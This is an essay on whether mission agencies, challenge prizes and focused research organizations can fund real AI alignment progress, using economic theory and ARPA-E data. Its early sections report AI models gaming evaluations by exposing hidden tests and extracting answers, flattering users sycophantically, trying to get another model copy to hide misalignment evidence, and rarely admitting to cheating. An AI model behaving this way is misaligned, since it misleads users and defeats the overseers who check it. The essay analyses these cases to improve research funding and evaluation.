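# Can mission agencies and challenge prizes produce real alignment progress?

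## What are these three ways of funding research, and what would count as alignment progress?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. Governments and philanthropists can fund this work with research grants, as they fund most science, or in three less common ways. First, a public agency can give one manager a technical goal and a budget, and let that manager hire teams and drop the ones that fall behind. DARPA, the American military's research agency, made this approach famous. Second, a sponsor can promise a prize to whoever reaches a goal. Third, a funder can back a small organization that exists for a few years to build one tool or dataset. All three depend, much more than grants do, on someone being able to define success in advance. That is hard to do in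 alignment, and a fairly small accident in 2025 shows why.

### A failure that passed its tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The updated model's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, although OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage such sycophancy. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update.

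OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. In reinforcement learning, the relevant stage of training, the model answers prompts, reward signals rate the answers, and the training procedure makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

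OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. The model generally did well on the company's standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test that measured sycophancy. It gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called that decision wrong.

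This alignment failure was relatively easy to detect. Anybody can recognise flattery when they read it, and OpenAI saw that something had gone wrong after only a weekend of watching the model in use. Failures are harder to detect when a model can do things its testers cannot easily follow, or can tell that it is being tested.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, ran into this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's score is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The model scored about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating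 as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Those figures measure what the model can do. METR's reasoning about what it is inclined to do matters more to anyone hoping to pay for results. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, since that suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. The incidents that OpenAI disclosed to METR already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. So the number of observed failures could fall because a model has become safer or because it has become better at hiding them,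 and a funder who paid for the decline would pay in both cases. METR argues that to tell these cases apart, evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems, which the usual pre-release test does not give them.

GPT-5.6 Sol is not unusual in this respect. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model the institute checked for cheating attempted it some of the time. AISI defines cheating as any shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules, whether or not there is an intention to deceive. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. AISI gives AI safety research as an example of a field where successful cheating would be especially dangerous, because success there is hard to verify.

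### Four ways to pay

Under an ordinary grant, the researcher picks the question, other researchers review the proposals, and the funder uses their advice to choose among them. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, describe grants as upfront payments for output that nobody can fully specify or write into a contract. The funder carries the risk because it cannot ask for its money back if the project fails. One of their examples is a grant from America's National Science Foundation to a young MIT professor, Ronald Rivest, under the title "concrete computational complexity". Rivest and two colleagues used the money to develop RSA, a cryptographic system that the Foundation had not asked for and could hardly have foreseen, and that opened the way to secure internet commerce. Many other projects funded by grants came to little, and there is some evidence that peer reviewers screen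 out the most novel proposals.

In an ARPA-style programme, a single programme manager, appointed temporarily by the agency, sets a technical goal, picks the teams, tests them against milestones and may stop or redirect the work. The name comes from DARPA, and the model has spread to other mission agencies, which are public bodies that fund research to reach a stated practical goal. They include IARPA for the American intelligence services, ARPA-E for energy and ARIA in Britain. Anyone proposing a DARPA programme must first answer the eight questions of the *Heilmeier Catechism*, written by George Heilmeier, a DARPA director in the 1970s. The first is "What are you trying to do?", which must be answered without jargon, and the last is about the mid-term and final "exams" that will check for success. The agency pays as the work proceeds and, like a grant-maker, bears most of the cost of failure,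 but it can limit that cost by ending funding early for a team that keeps missing its milestones.

An inducement prize, or challenge prize, is money promised in advance to whoever first or best meets a stated goal. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) distinguishes it from awards like the Nobel Prize, which honour past achievements. Raymond Orteig, a New York hotel owner, offered an inducement prize in 1919 for a non-stop flight between New York and Paris, and Charles Lindbergh won it in 1927. The sponsor chooses the goal and leaves the method to the contestants. It pays only if somebody succeeds, so the contestants bear most of the risk. They also have to finance their own attempts, which Azoulay and Li consider a serious limit because a junior scientist who needs a laboratory cannot build one with money she may never win. Sponsors sometimes award a retroactive prize instead,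 paying for completed work they judge valuable without having announced a target beforehand.

The focused research organization, or FRO, is the newest of these. It is a nonprofit run like a start-up, and it builds a tool, dataset or method as a public good. Its project should need more engineering than a university laboratory can provide and promise too little profit for a company. E11 Bio, for instance, is building an imaging system to make mapping brain wiring a hundred times cheaper. Marblestone and Gamick began launching FROs through Convergent Research, the nonprofit they founded in 2021. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, they say they looked for projects that would take a team of 10 to 30 full-time staff three to seven years, on a budget of $20–50 million. The founding team and its backers agree on the goal together. Convergent tries to secure as much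 of the budget as possible at the start, because an FRO that runs short halfway through finds it hard to raise more. The backers therefore carry nearly all the financial risk.

Economists such as Christopher Snyder of Dartmouth distinguish push funding, which pays for attempts in advance, from pull funding, which pays for success afterwards. Grants and FROs are push funding and inducement prizes are pull funding. An ARPA-style programme mixes the two, since the agency pays for effort but only as long as the results keep coming. *Market Shaping Resources*, from the Market Shaping Accelerator, a research initiative that Snyder helps to direct, recommends pull funding where a sponsor knows what it needs but not who could best develop it, or how. Another advantage is that the innovators, who know more than the sponsor about their chances, take on the technical risk. All pull funding, however,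 requires a result that somebody can recognise.

### Milestones, proxies and Goodhart's law

A milestone is a result specified in advance that an outsider can check. Netflix had an unusually good one in 2006, when it offered $1 million to any team that could sufficiently improve its film recommendations. It released a large set of past ratings and chose one measure of success, the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. More than 2,000 teams entered, all knowing from the start how Netflix would judge them. Azoulay and Li tell this story mainly as a warning. They argue that in many fields no funder could write down the winning conditions before seeing any entries, and that forcing an exploratory question to fit a contest may lead to worse answers. They conclude that prizes beat other mechanisms over a narrower range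 of problems than their advocates admit. If they are right, the case for prizes in alignment depends on how many alignment problems anyone can specify in advance.

Specifying goals can be hard even for engineers with a well-defined thing to build. Marblestone and Gamick at first modelled many of their milestones on DARPA's contracts, which set specific, quantitative goals for the middle and end of a project. They found that teams could not forecast the right milestones years ahead. They now advise a fixed long-range aim, points at which a team decides whether to continue at all, and nearer goals that it revises several times a year. Their evidence is their own experience as founders rather than a controlled comparison, but it is plausible. However, outsiders will find it harder to hold a team to goals that it keeps revising.

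Even a clear milestone may measure the wrong thing. Netflix wanted customers to be more willing to pay for its service, and it used prediction error as a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for what the funder wants. OpenAI also calls its standard test questions a proxy, in its case for how useful a model will be to its users.

Proxies are unavoidable and often harmless until someone starts optimizing for them. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure used as a target tends to stop measuring what it did. For example, when OpenAI only read users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, a thumbs-down usually meant that something was wrong with the answer. Once the company trained a model to earn approval, the model could do so by agreeing with the user, so a thumbs-up became weaker evidence of a good answer.

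Prize contestants and research teams respond to a target too, and they are cleverer about it than a training procedure. A funder who offers a million dollars for a better score will get work on improving that score. Keeping the test data secret stops people from memorising answers, but it doesn't fix a measure that is a poor proxy, and GPT-5.6 Sol went after the hidden tests themselves.

### What counts as real progress

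A funder of alignment research therefore needs a goal that can't be reduced to a score. AISI's *Our priority research areas*, which sets out what the British institute hopes to fund, names two challenges. One is to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems may attempt them. The other is to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Both goals are sensible, but neither is a milestone, because an outsider could not tell from the wording when somebody had met it.

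Both still point to a usable standard. A result counts as real alignment progress if it makes misaligned behaviour less likely in systems people will deploy, or gives better grounds for judging how likely it is. Misaligned behaviour here means behaviour that departs from what developers and users intend. A safeguard that blocks a harmful act therefore counts, even if the model remains as inclined to the act as before.

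In the ChatGPT case, a better mix of reward signals would have met the first half of the standard, because fewer people would have used a sycophantic model. A sycophancy test in place before April 25 would have met the second half, regardless of how OpenAI responded to the result. Discouraging findings can also meet the standard. AISI's finding that models often do not admit to cheating makes no model safer, but it removes a reason for confidence that a developer might otherwise have relied on.

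The standard specifies "systems people will deploy" because researchers often work on small models, or on models they have deliberately given a fault. Such work counts to the extent that there is reason to expect the result to carry over to deployed systems. The standard is based on the chance of misbehavior rather than a record of failures because METR worries that a clean record may come from concealment. This makes the standard hard to apply, since nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will misbehave next year, and two well-informed people can disagree about how much the same result changed it.

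Three other outcomes are much easier to count, and funders will be tempted to report them instead. A higher score on a test is progress only if the test tracks the chance of misaligned behaviour, and the sycophantic GPT-4o did well on its tests. The number of papers measures only activity. The number of people working in the field is an input, though a harder one to dismiss. Azoulay and Li point out that the promise of any one line of research is hard to predict and can shift, so funding people and equipment may keep producing benefits for longer than funding a particular project. They think prizes and contracts are poorly suited to this because both are tied to specific goals.

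A further reason to care about people in alignment is that someone has to invent the test for a milestone before an agency can run a programme against it or a sponsor can offer a prize for reaching it. This takes researchers who know the problem well enough to see how a model or a contestant might pass the test without solving anything. Newcomers attracted by a contest can become such researchers if they stay in the field after it ends.

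## When should a funder pay for effort, for milestones or for results?

Economists have mostly treated this as a question about who knows what before the work begins. Brian Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared three ways to encourage invention: a patent, which lets the inventor charge monopoly prices for some years; a prize for delivering the invention; and a contract that pays for the research. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, credit Wright with the first formal account of how the choice should depend on what one side knows and the other doesn't about the invention's value, its cost and how likely an attempt is to succeed.

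Gallini and Scotchmer see no reason for patents if the sponsor knows the costs and values of projects as well as the researchers do. The sponsor can then choose the projects with the largest net benefit and pay for them on delivery, without anyone paying monopoly prices. If only firms know the costs and values, patents look better, because a firm that misjudges its invention loses its own money and the sponsor doesn't have to judge anything. A prize fits the case in between, where the sponsor knows what a solution is worth but not who can produce it or how cheaply. Armies are often in this position when they order equipment, since they define its value themselves. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) points out that contracts have an advantage when everybody knows the possible approaches and any of them might fail, because the sponsor can spread its money over several approaches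 and move it as evidence comes in.

Patents are not much help in alignment, because a method that makes models less likely to deceive people benefits many who would never pay for it, and its inventor could collect only a small part of its value. That leaves contracts, grants and prizes. Wright's comparison, however, mostly assumes that the sponsor can recognise a solution.

### Paying for effort, with a right to stop

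The simplest way to pay for effort would be to reimburse researchers' costs. Maurer and Scotchmer explain that this works badly because the sponsor sees the accounts but cannot tell necessary spending from waste. A grant fixes the sum in advance, but a researcher could take the money and do nothing.

They argue that most researchers do the work because they want the next grant. Suppose a researcher has λ fundable ideas a year, each idea costs c to carry out, each grant pays ρ, and she discounts future money at a rate r. Shirking saves her c now but loses her all later grants, which are worth (λ/r)(ρ − c), so she does the work if c is at most λρ/(λ + r). At a discount rate of 10%, a researcher with an idea every two years will carry out work that costs up to 83% of the grant, while one with an idea every ten years will do so only up to 50%. The system thus tends to keep the people with the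 most ideas, although the funder never observes how creative anyone is.

Under this arrangement, the funder has to know whether a researcher delivered, but not what the result was worth. The simple version assumes that honest work never fails. Maurer and Scotchmer say that where it can fail, the funder also has to look at a researcher's record of successes. The threat also depends on the funder having future grants to withhold, so a philanthropist who plans to spend everything within three years cannot rely on it much.

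A funder who can judge progress along the way has a stronger tool, the right to end the agreement. Lerner and Malmendier (2008), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, studied 580 agreements in biotechnology, where a company that finances research may worry that the researchers will spend its money on other projects. If the contract cannot specify the research, their theory recommends letting the company end the agreement and keep broad property rights when it does. This threat deters researchers from diverting the money, while the company is deterred from quitting opportunistically because ending the agreement is costly. Termination rights were more common where the research was hard to specify, as the theory predicts, though this doesn't show that the projects went better. An ARPA programme manager's power to drop a team rests on the same logic.

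Milestones also help a sponsor decide what to fund next. Maurer and Scotchmer's example is nuclear fusion, for which physicists have at least twenty approaches. In the 1960s the Soviet tokamak, which confines hot gas with magnets, outperformed other approaches in trials, and by 1972 laboratories outside the Soviet Union had completed or begun at least seventeen tokamaks. Private rivals might have suppressed the evidence to protect a lead. But when Maurer and Scotchmer wrote in 2003, no approach had reached the goal and no experiment had definitively ruled one out. It is sensible for a sponsor to fund the approach with the best milestone results, but an approach that leads at an early stage may still fail.

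### A $10 million prize, worked through

Maurer and Scotchmer use a version of Wright's model to work out how many teams will compete for a reward. If n teams try independently and each fails with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − pⁿ. Teams keep entering until the average winnings no longer cover the cost of an attempt.

Suppose a prize is worth $10 million, entry costs $0.5 million and each team has a 10% chance of success. With n equally matched entrants, each can expect to win 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/n million dollars. This is $0.509 million with 16 entrants and $0.490 million with 17, so 16 enter. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 81%. The teams spend $8 million in total and the sponsor pays out $8.15 million on average, so the sponsor covers roughly the full cost of the research, including the failed attempts.

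Sixteen teams may be too many or too few, depending on how much a solution is worth to society. If it is worth $10 million, the best number is seven, because an eighth team would add less than it costs. If it is worth $50 million, the best number is 22. Entrants have no reason to do this calculation, because they compare their costs with the prize.

The contest also duplicates a lot of work. In nearly half of such contests two or more teams succeed, although the sponsor needs only one solution. If the sponsor instead paid the same teams to try one after another and stopped at the first success, it would have the same 81% chance of getting a solution and would spend about $4.1 million on average, roughly half as much. But this could take much longer, since the sixteenth team would start only after fifteen failures, and a funder who expects dangerous AI systems soon may prefer to pay double.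 The 81% also assumes that the teams fail for unrelated reasons. If all sixteen try the same idea and it has a 10% chance of working, the contest has a 10% chance too.

The calculation so far assumes that the judges make no mistakes. If their test instead passes every real solution and 10% of failed entries, and the number of entries stays at 16, each entry passes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Failed entries account for 0.09 of that, so the probability that a passing entry is actually a failure is 0.09/0.19, or about 47%.

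If the sponsor has to choose at random among the entries that pass, a real solution wins in only 51% of contests and a failure wins in 46%. From the outside, the contest would still seem to be going well, because the sponsor now pays out 97% of the time, up from 81%.

Assuming that the number of entrants stays at 16 makes this look better than it would be. A team with no chance of solving the problem could still win about 3% of the time, so entering would be worth $300,000 on average. Anyone who can produce a plausible but failed solution for less than that has a reason to enter, and cheap AI labour would lower the cost. The error rate is also unlikely to stay at 10% once contestants study the test.

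Raising the prize to $20 million would attract more teams, but 47% of passing entries would still be false. A better test would lower that share, and harder problems need much better tests. If each team had a 1% chance of success, 91% of the entries that passed the same test would be false. To keep the share under 10%, judges could wrongly pass about one in 80 failed entries when teams succeed 10% of the time, but only about one in 900 when they succeed 1% of the time. Alignment has many problems this hard and few tests anywhere near that good, so a funder with a prize budget should probably spend on verification first.

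### Paying for the best entry

A sponsor who cannot define success in advance can promise to pay whoever comes closest to what it wants. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) analyses such tournaments for research where the sponsor cannot observe effort and a court cannot verify results. A fixed prize removes one reason to distrust the sponsor because, as Maurer and Scotchmer explain, a sponsor who must give the money to somebody gains nothing by pretending that the best entry is poor.

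Taylor also found that a sponsor should limit the number of entrants, because each researcher makes less effort as the number of rivals grows. *Optimal Design of Research Contests* (Che and Gale, 2003) found that, in a large class of contests, the sponsor does best to invite just two suppliers and let each bid the prize it wants if chosen. A supplier that asks for too much risks losing to the other. If one supplier is more efficient, the sponsor should handicap it so that the weaker one can still compete.

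In Maurer and Scotchmer's simplified example of this rivalry, an innovation is worth $10 million and either of two identical firms could develop it for $2 million. In equilibrium, each firm stays out 20% of the time. Both stay out in 4% of contests, leaving the sponsor without the innovation, and in 64% both do the work and one of them does it for nothing.

*Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* covers 755 real software contests in which the organisers assigned 2,775 contestants at random. Most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. Open entry might therefore suit a sponsor who needs one excellent answer, even if it discourages everybody else.

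A funder can also split a prize among several contestants. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) found in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* that a single prize draws the most total effort when luck has modest effects, but that sharing the money works better when luck occasionally produces extreme results, as it can in creative work. Halac, Kartik and Liu consider goals that may be impossible in *Contests for Experimentation*. If successes are announced as they happen, contestants know when nobody has succeeded yet and gradually lose hope. A sponsor can often get more work from them by keeping any success secret and later dividing the prize among those who succeeded.

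These designs were built for a milder problem than the one in alignment. Economists call a result unverifiable when the sponsor cannot prove its quality to a court. In most of these economic models the sponsor can still see which entry is best, but a sponsor of alignment research often cannot. If its test ranks an AI model that hides bad behaviour above one that shows a little of it, the sponsor will pay the wrong team, and the promise to pay somebody makes this worse.

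### Measured and unmeasured work

Paying people by a good measure of one part of their job can do harm when another part isn't measured. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her pupils test answers to improve her own rating.

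In the model, a worker divides her time between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. For a fixed wage, she is willing to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she follows the employer's wishes. If the employer pays any bonus for the measured task, an hour on that task earns her more than an hour on the other, so she spends all her time on it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer is better off paying a fixed wage, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

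That stark result assumes that an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other and replaces it. More generally, if the employer can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all, the best bonus for a unit of the first is B₁ − kB₂. B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more work on each task, and k is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If the measured work is worth $100, the unmeasured work $80 and k is one half, the bonus should be $60. If the two kinds of work help each other, k is negative and the bonus should exceed $100.

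So a funder of alignment research has to ask what work a prize would pull people away from. Suppose a prize rewards high scores at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. If contestants learn how models work inside along the way, k may well be negative. But if they spend a year tuning their software to the quirks of one test set, when they would otherwise have looked for failures that nobody has a test for, k is large and the prize may do net harm.

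Holmstrom and Milgrom's main remedy is to divide the jobs. One worker does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest for a steadier wage. A funder could likewise offer prizes to people who break a safeguard and pay salaries to people who decide which safeguards matter. This works only when the tasks can be separated, so it doesn't help when the same person designs a training method and decides how to test it.

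### Designs for goals that are hard to specify

Teams competing for a prize have a reason to keep their results to themselves, including failed approaches that others could avoid repeating. In the July 2026 essay *AI safety prizes*, AI policy writer Oscar Delaney suggests intermediate prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners share what they found. Intermediate prizes also shorten the wait for money, but a team without savings still has to finance the work leading to the first prize.

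Grants can cover that stage. NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts paid up to $75,000 to explore an idea for space propulsion and up to $500,000 to validate one it liked. In the 1970s the US Air Force paid two companies at a time to build rival prototypes, compared them in flight, and gave the winner a production contract. This process led to the F-16 and F-18 fighters. Because the Air Force paid for both prototypes, neither company had to risk its survival on winning.

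Theory supports mixtures like these. Gallini and Scotchmer report that even a sponsor who knows an invention's value should generally combine fixed payments with prizes, because it has to choose efficient firms and get them to work at the right speed. Che, Iossa and Rey, in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, study sponsors who want an idea and then someone to carry it out. Their best design combines a cash prize with a contract for the follow-on work, and favours the inventor for that contract only if the idea is valuable enough. In alignment, a sponsor might fund several teams to develop a safeguard, pay a bonus to the one whose safeguard survives attack, and hire that team to adapt it to a model in wide use.

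An expert panel can judge qualities that no score captures. Delaney objects that panels take up experts' time and that entrants may learn to look good to the judges instead of doing good work. In terms of the worked example, a panel is a test with an unknown false-pass rate. A sponsor could estimate that rate by planting a few entries with hidden flaws among the real ones, but the estimate would cover only the kinds of flaw the sponsor had thought of.

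Retroactive prizes let judges wait for more evidence. In eighteenth-century Lyon, silk weavers who had improved their craft could petition a committee for payment, which judged claims partly by how many other weavers had adopted the improvement. Adoption was good evidence of an improvement's value because weavers could see whether a technique helped them. It is weaker evidence in alignment, where a company may adopt a training method because it is cheap or because users like the result. Small retroactive prizes have rewarded work on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it.

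A reader of Delaney's essay proposed a much larger version, the Rolling Hindsight prize. Ten successive juries would judge each of ten years, the first jury one year later and the last ten years later. Each jury would award $10 million to whoever did most to make things go well in the year being judged, so the scheme would cost $1 billion over twenty years. Later juries could reward work that earlier ones had overlooked, but the prize would not recover money from people whose work turned out to be worthless. Researchers would also have to trust future juries without knowing who would be on them.

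An advance market commitment is a promise to subsidise purchases of a product that does not yet exist or that nobody makes in sufficient quantity. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reviews the first large one. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Manufacturers had to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, each received a share of the fund in proportion to the capacity it promised. GSK and Pfizer each first committed to 30 million doses a year, 15% of the projected need, which entitled each to $225 million.

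The promise addresses what economists call hold-up. Once a company has paid for its research and factory, buyers can press it to sell for little more than production costs. A company that expects this will invest too little or stay away. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) shows in a formal model that a commitment can solve this problem, but the best design depends heavily on how far development has gone.

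By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the pneumococcal vaccine, and Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate of 700,000 lives saved. They acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. Their best comparison is with rotavirus vaccine, which the same international body supported without one. In the poorer countries, pneumococcal coverage caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. *Unjournal Evals*, an outside evaluation of the paper, recommends further robustness checks on its estimates. Suitable vaccines were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge, so the programme is better evidence about speeding up production than about prompting an invention.

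The scheme required receiving countries to pay part of the price, a feature that would be useful for goals that are hard to specify. Kremer and colleagues think such payments are especially important for inventions that are still far off, because a product may meet its technical specification and still not be what people need. The buyer's willingness to pay is a second test, separate from the sponsor's. An alignment funder could ask AI developers to share the cost of a new monitoring tool and see which ones agreed. Their decisions would show whether the tool was practical to use, though a developer might also turn down a good tool because it revealed too much.

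### Delaney's case for and against AI safety prizes

Delaney favours prizes where the winner is hard to predict, a solution is easy to check and publicity would help. By that standard, his best candidates concern computer hardware. One is an advance market commitment for devices that would restrict data centres to inference, so that they could run AI models but not train them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued for retrofitting data centres in this way. A sponsor could also pay for a working prototype that met set limits on cost and quality. Engineers can specify such devices in detail, which makes them attractive prize targets, but limiting training does not make any model better aligned.

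Delaney is pessimistic that anyone can write a detailed technical target for alignment itself. He considers a grand prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, that would pay out only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with high certainty that somebody had solved alignment. He doubts that one big prize at the end is the best approach, since progress will probably come in many steps. Annual prizes for the best papers would reward those steps, but would require a lot of the judges' time.

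Delaney is more hopeful about AI control, the study of safeguards that work even if a model is misaligned. Contestants might have to build a supervisor from a weak model to catch malicious actions by a stronger one that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. The rules would set a minimum reliability and limit computing power. This is a much clearer target, but it still has the multitask problem, because contestants would have little reason to study misaligned models other than the one in the contest. In interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, he worries that the field may change direction and leave a prize tied to a method that researchers have abandoned.

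Delaney also argues that if a philanthropist's investments are growing quickly, promising a prize and paying it in a few years is cheaper than handing out grants today. He thinks this could easily more than double what the money buys.

One reader objected that contestants care about the delay too. If everybody can double their money in a year, a researcher values £2 million next year no more than £1 million now. The objection is correct, but how much the delay matters depends on two rates. If the funder's money grows at rate g and contestants discount future money at rate d, a dollar set aside for T years is worth ((1 + g)/(1 + d))ᵀ dollars to them today. When the two rates are equal, the advantage of paying later disappears. Researchers who have to borrow, or give up a salary, may well have a discount rate higher than the funder's growth rate. With 20% growth, a 40% discount rate and a three-year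 wait, each dollar the funder sets aside is worth only 63 cents to a contestant today.

The argument still holds in some cases. A funder who holds shares in a fast-growing AI company may earn returns that most researchers cannot get, and researchers with secure salaries may not mind waiting to be paid. But the people most likely to accept those terms already have jobs or savings, so a field that wants newcomers would lose some of them in exchange for the discount.

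Delaney also sees prizes as useful for donors who work at AI companies. Some researchers would hesitate to take a grant from these donors, and a prize with clear criteria and independent judges would reduce that concern.

In the replies to the essay's forum version, which Delaney posted as OscarD, a reader named Austin argued that supporters of prizes underestimate the work of finding entrants, giving them quick feedback and making it easy to take part. Austin thought that a large prize matters less than people suppose, and that an annual award for the best safety work could rely mainly on prestige. Another reader, Chris Leong, answered that money can help a new award gain prestige.

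## What has the ARPA model achieved, and under what conditions?

The manager of an ARPA-style programme can change the teams, budgets and targets during the work, so more depends on one person's judgement than in a prize, where the sponsor sets the rules before anyone starts. The best data on how managers use this freedom come from ARPA-E, the American energy agency, which gave researchers access to its files. DARPA's record is longer and more famous, but most of what people know about it comes from histories and memoirs, which give more attention to successes than to failures.

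### One programme from start to finish

In 2010 ARPA-E launched BEEST, a programme to develop better batteries for electric cars. To run such programmes, the agency hires technical experts as programme directors for three years at a time. Since they can't make a career there, they have little reason to avoid risks. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review that Congress required, new directors spend their first 12 to 18 months running programmes they have inherited and designing one of their own, whose design they have to defend to their colleagues. Several former directors told the reviewers that the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it.

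DARPA's managers prepare for the same kind of argument by answering the Heilmeier questions. A manager has to state the aim without jargon and explain how people do the job today, where current practice falls short, what is new in the proposed approach and why it should work. The manager also has to say who would care if it did, what the risks are, how much it will cost and how long it will take. The last question, about the mid-term and final exams that will check for success, is probably the hardest to bluff, because a manager can make a vague aim sound exciting in answer to the other seven but nobody can write an exam for it.

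ARPA-E's BEEST program had unusually clear criteria for success. According to *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024), ARPA-E wanted battery systems that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and 300 per litre and cost at most $250 per kilowatt-hour. A typical lithium-ion system then cost $800–1,200 per kilowatt-hour. Weight and volume are easy to check, but cost is harder because a laboratory prototype has no market price.

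Applicants to ARPA-E first sent short concept papers, and the agency encouraged some of them to write full proposals. Outside experts scored these from 1 to 5, and the applicants could reply to the criticisms. The programme director then recommended which to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agreed. BEEST, a battery programme, spent $35 million on ten teams. Some worked on new electrode materials, some on manufacturing and some on batteries without lithium. Directors want this variety, but an outside reviewer who sees only a few proposals cannot judge how well they fit together.

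Each team then negotiated milestones with the director and met the director at least every quarter to review its data. The director rated a project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed an important one and might not recover. A missed milestone did not automatically count against a team. The director could lower, postpone or drop a target that had been too ambitious, and could raise later targets if a team had met its earlier ones too easily.

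A weakness of these meetings is that the team supplies the data. For its exams, DARPA often pays a separate group with no stake in the result.

When ARPA funding ends, a company, an investor or a government department has to take the work further. Battery pack prices eventually fell below $250 per kilowatt-hour, but researchers and manufacturers worldwide were working towards that, so the price is poor evidence of what BEEST added. Researchers have had to compare projects with one another to find out whether the model works.

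### How ARPA-E's directors used their freedom

ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores but isn't bound by them, which gave Goldstein and Kearney an unusual chance to compare its programme directors' choices with the reviewers'. They obtained the scores of 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 and the results of 165 completed projects. They ranked the proposals in each programme by average score and found that 55% of the funded projects would have missed the cut if the scores had decided. That figure would have been about 69% if the directors had ignored the scores, so the directors followed the reviewers to some extent. Between proposals with the same average score, the directors tended to prefer the one that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer loved it. They were also more likely to fund a proposal that a reviewer had called "creative".

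The low-scoring projects seem to have done about as well as the others. Of all 165 projects, 45% led to a scientific publication, 42% to a patent application and 32% to some commercial step such as private investment, and Goldstein and Kearney found no consistent difference between the two groups. But the sample is small. They estimate that low-scoring projects were about 5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, with a margin of error from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. The directors' taste for risk might therefore have made results substantially worse without this being detectable in the data. It might also have had a large benefit that isn't visible yet, since one great success could take decades to appear. And nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down would have performed.

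For the National Academies' review, the same two researchers analysed how directors managed projects. Directors ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, fewer than 6%. They adjusted projects much more often. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the true share with changes is probably higher, because the agency's database did not record edits to existing milestones. On average, a project's budget grew by $0.2 million and its schedule by half a year.

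Directors rated projects red in 7% of all quarters. A red project had about a one-in-three chance of a better rating the next quarter, so a rule to stop at the first red rating would have ended some projects that recovered. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) reports that directors changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money also produced fewer early results. The directors may have correctly identified the weak projects, or those projects may have produced less because they had less time or money.

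These figures don't quite fit the model's reputation for ruthlessly ending projects. The threat of ending a project may be enough to keep researchers working on it as agreed, as in Lerner and Malmendier's theory of research contracts. Directors may also be reluctant to end projects they chose. Either way, a funder who copies the model should expect to spend much more time renegotiating milestones than cancelling contracts.

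The National Academies also found that 70% of projects changed directors at least once, usually because a director's term had ended. These projects were no more likely to end early or finish with a red rating than projects that kept the same director. This suggests that directors' freedom to manage may matter more than keeping one talented director throughout, although the agency rated the success of its own projects.

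### Did ARPA-E's money make a difference?

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants, start-ups funded by another Department of Energy office, and other young American clean-technology firms. The comparison covered 1,287 companies in all and adjusted for each firm's age, industry, and pre-2010 patents and venture capital.

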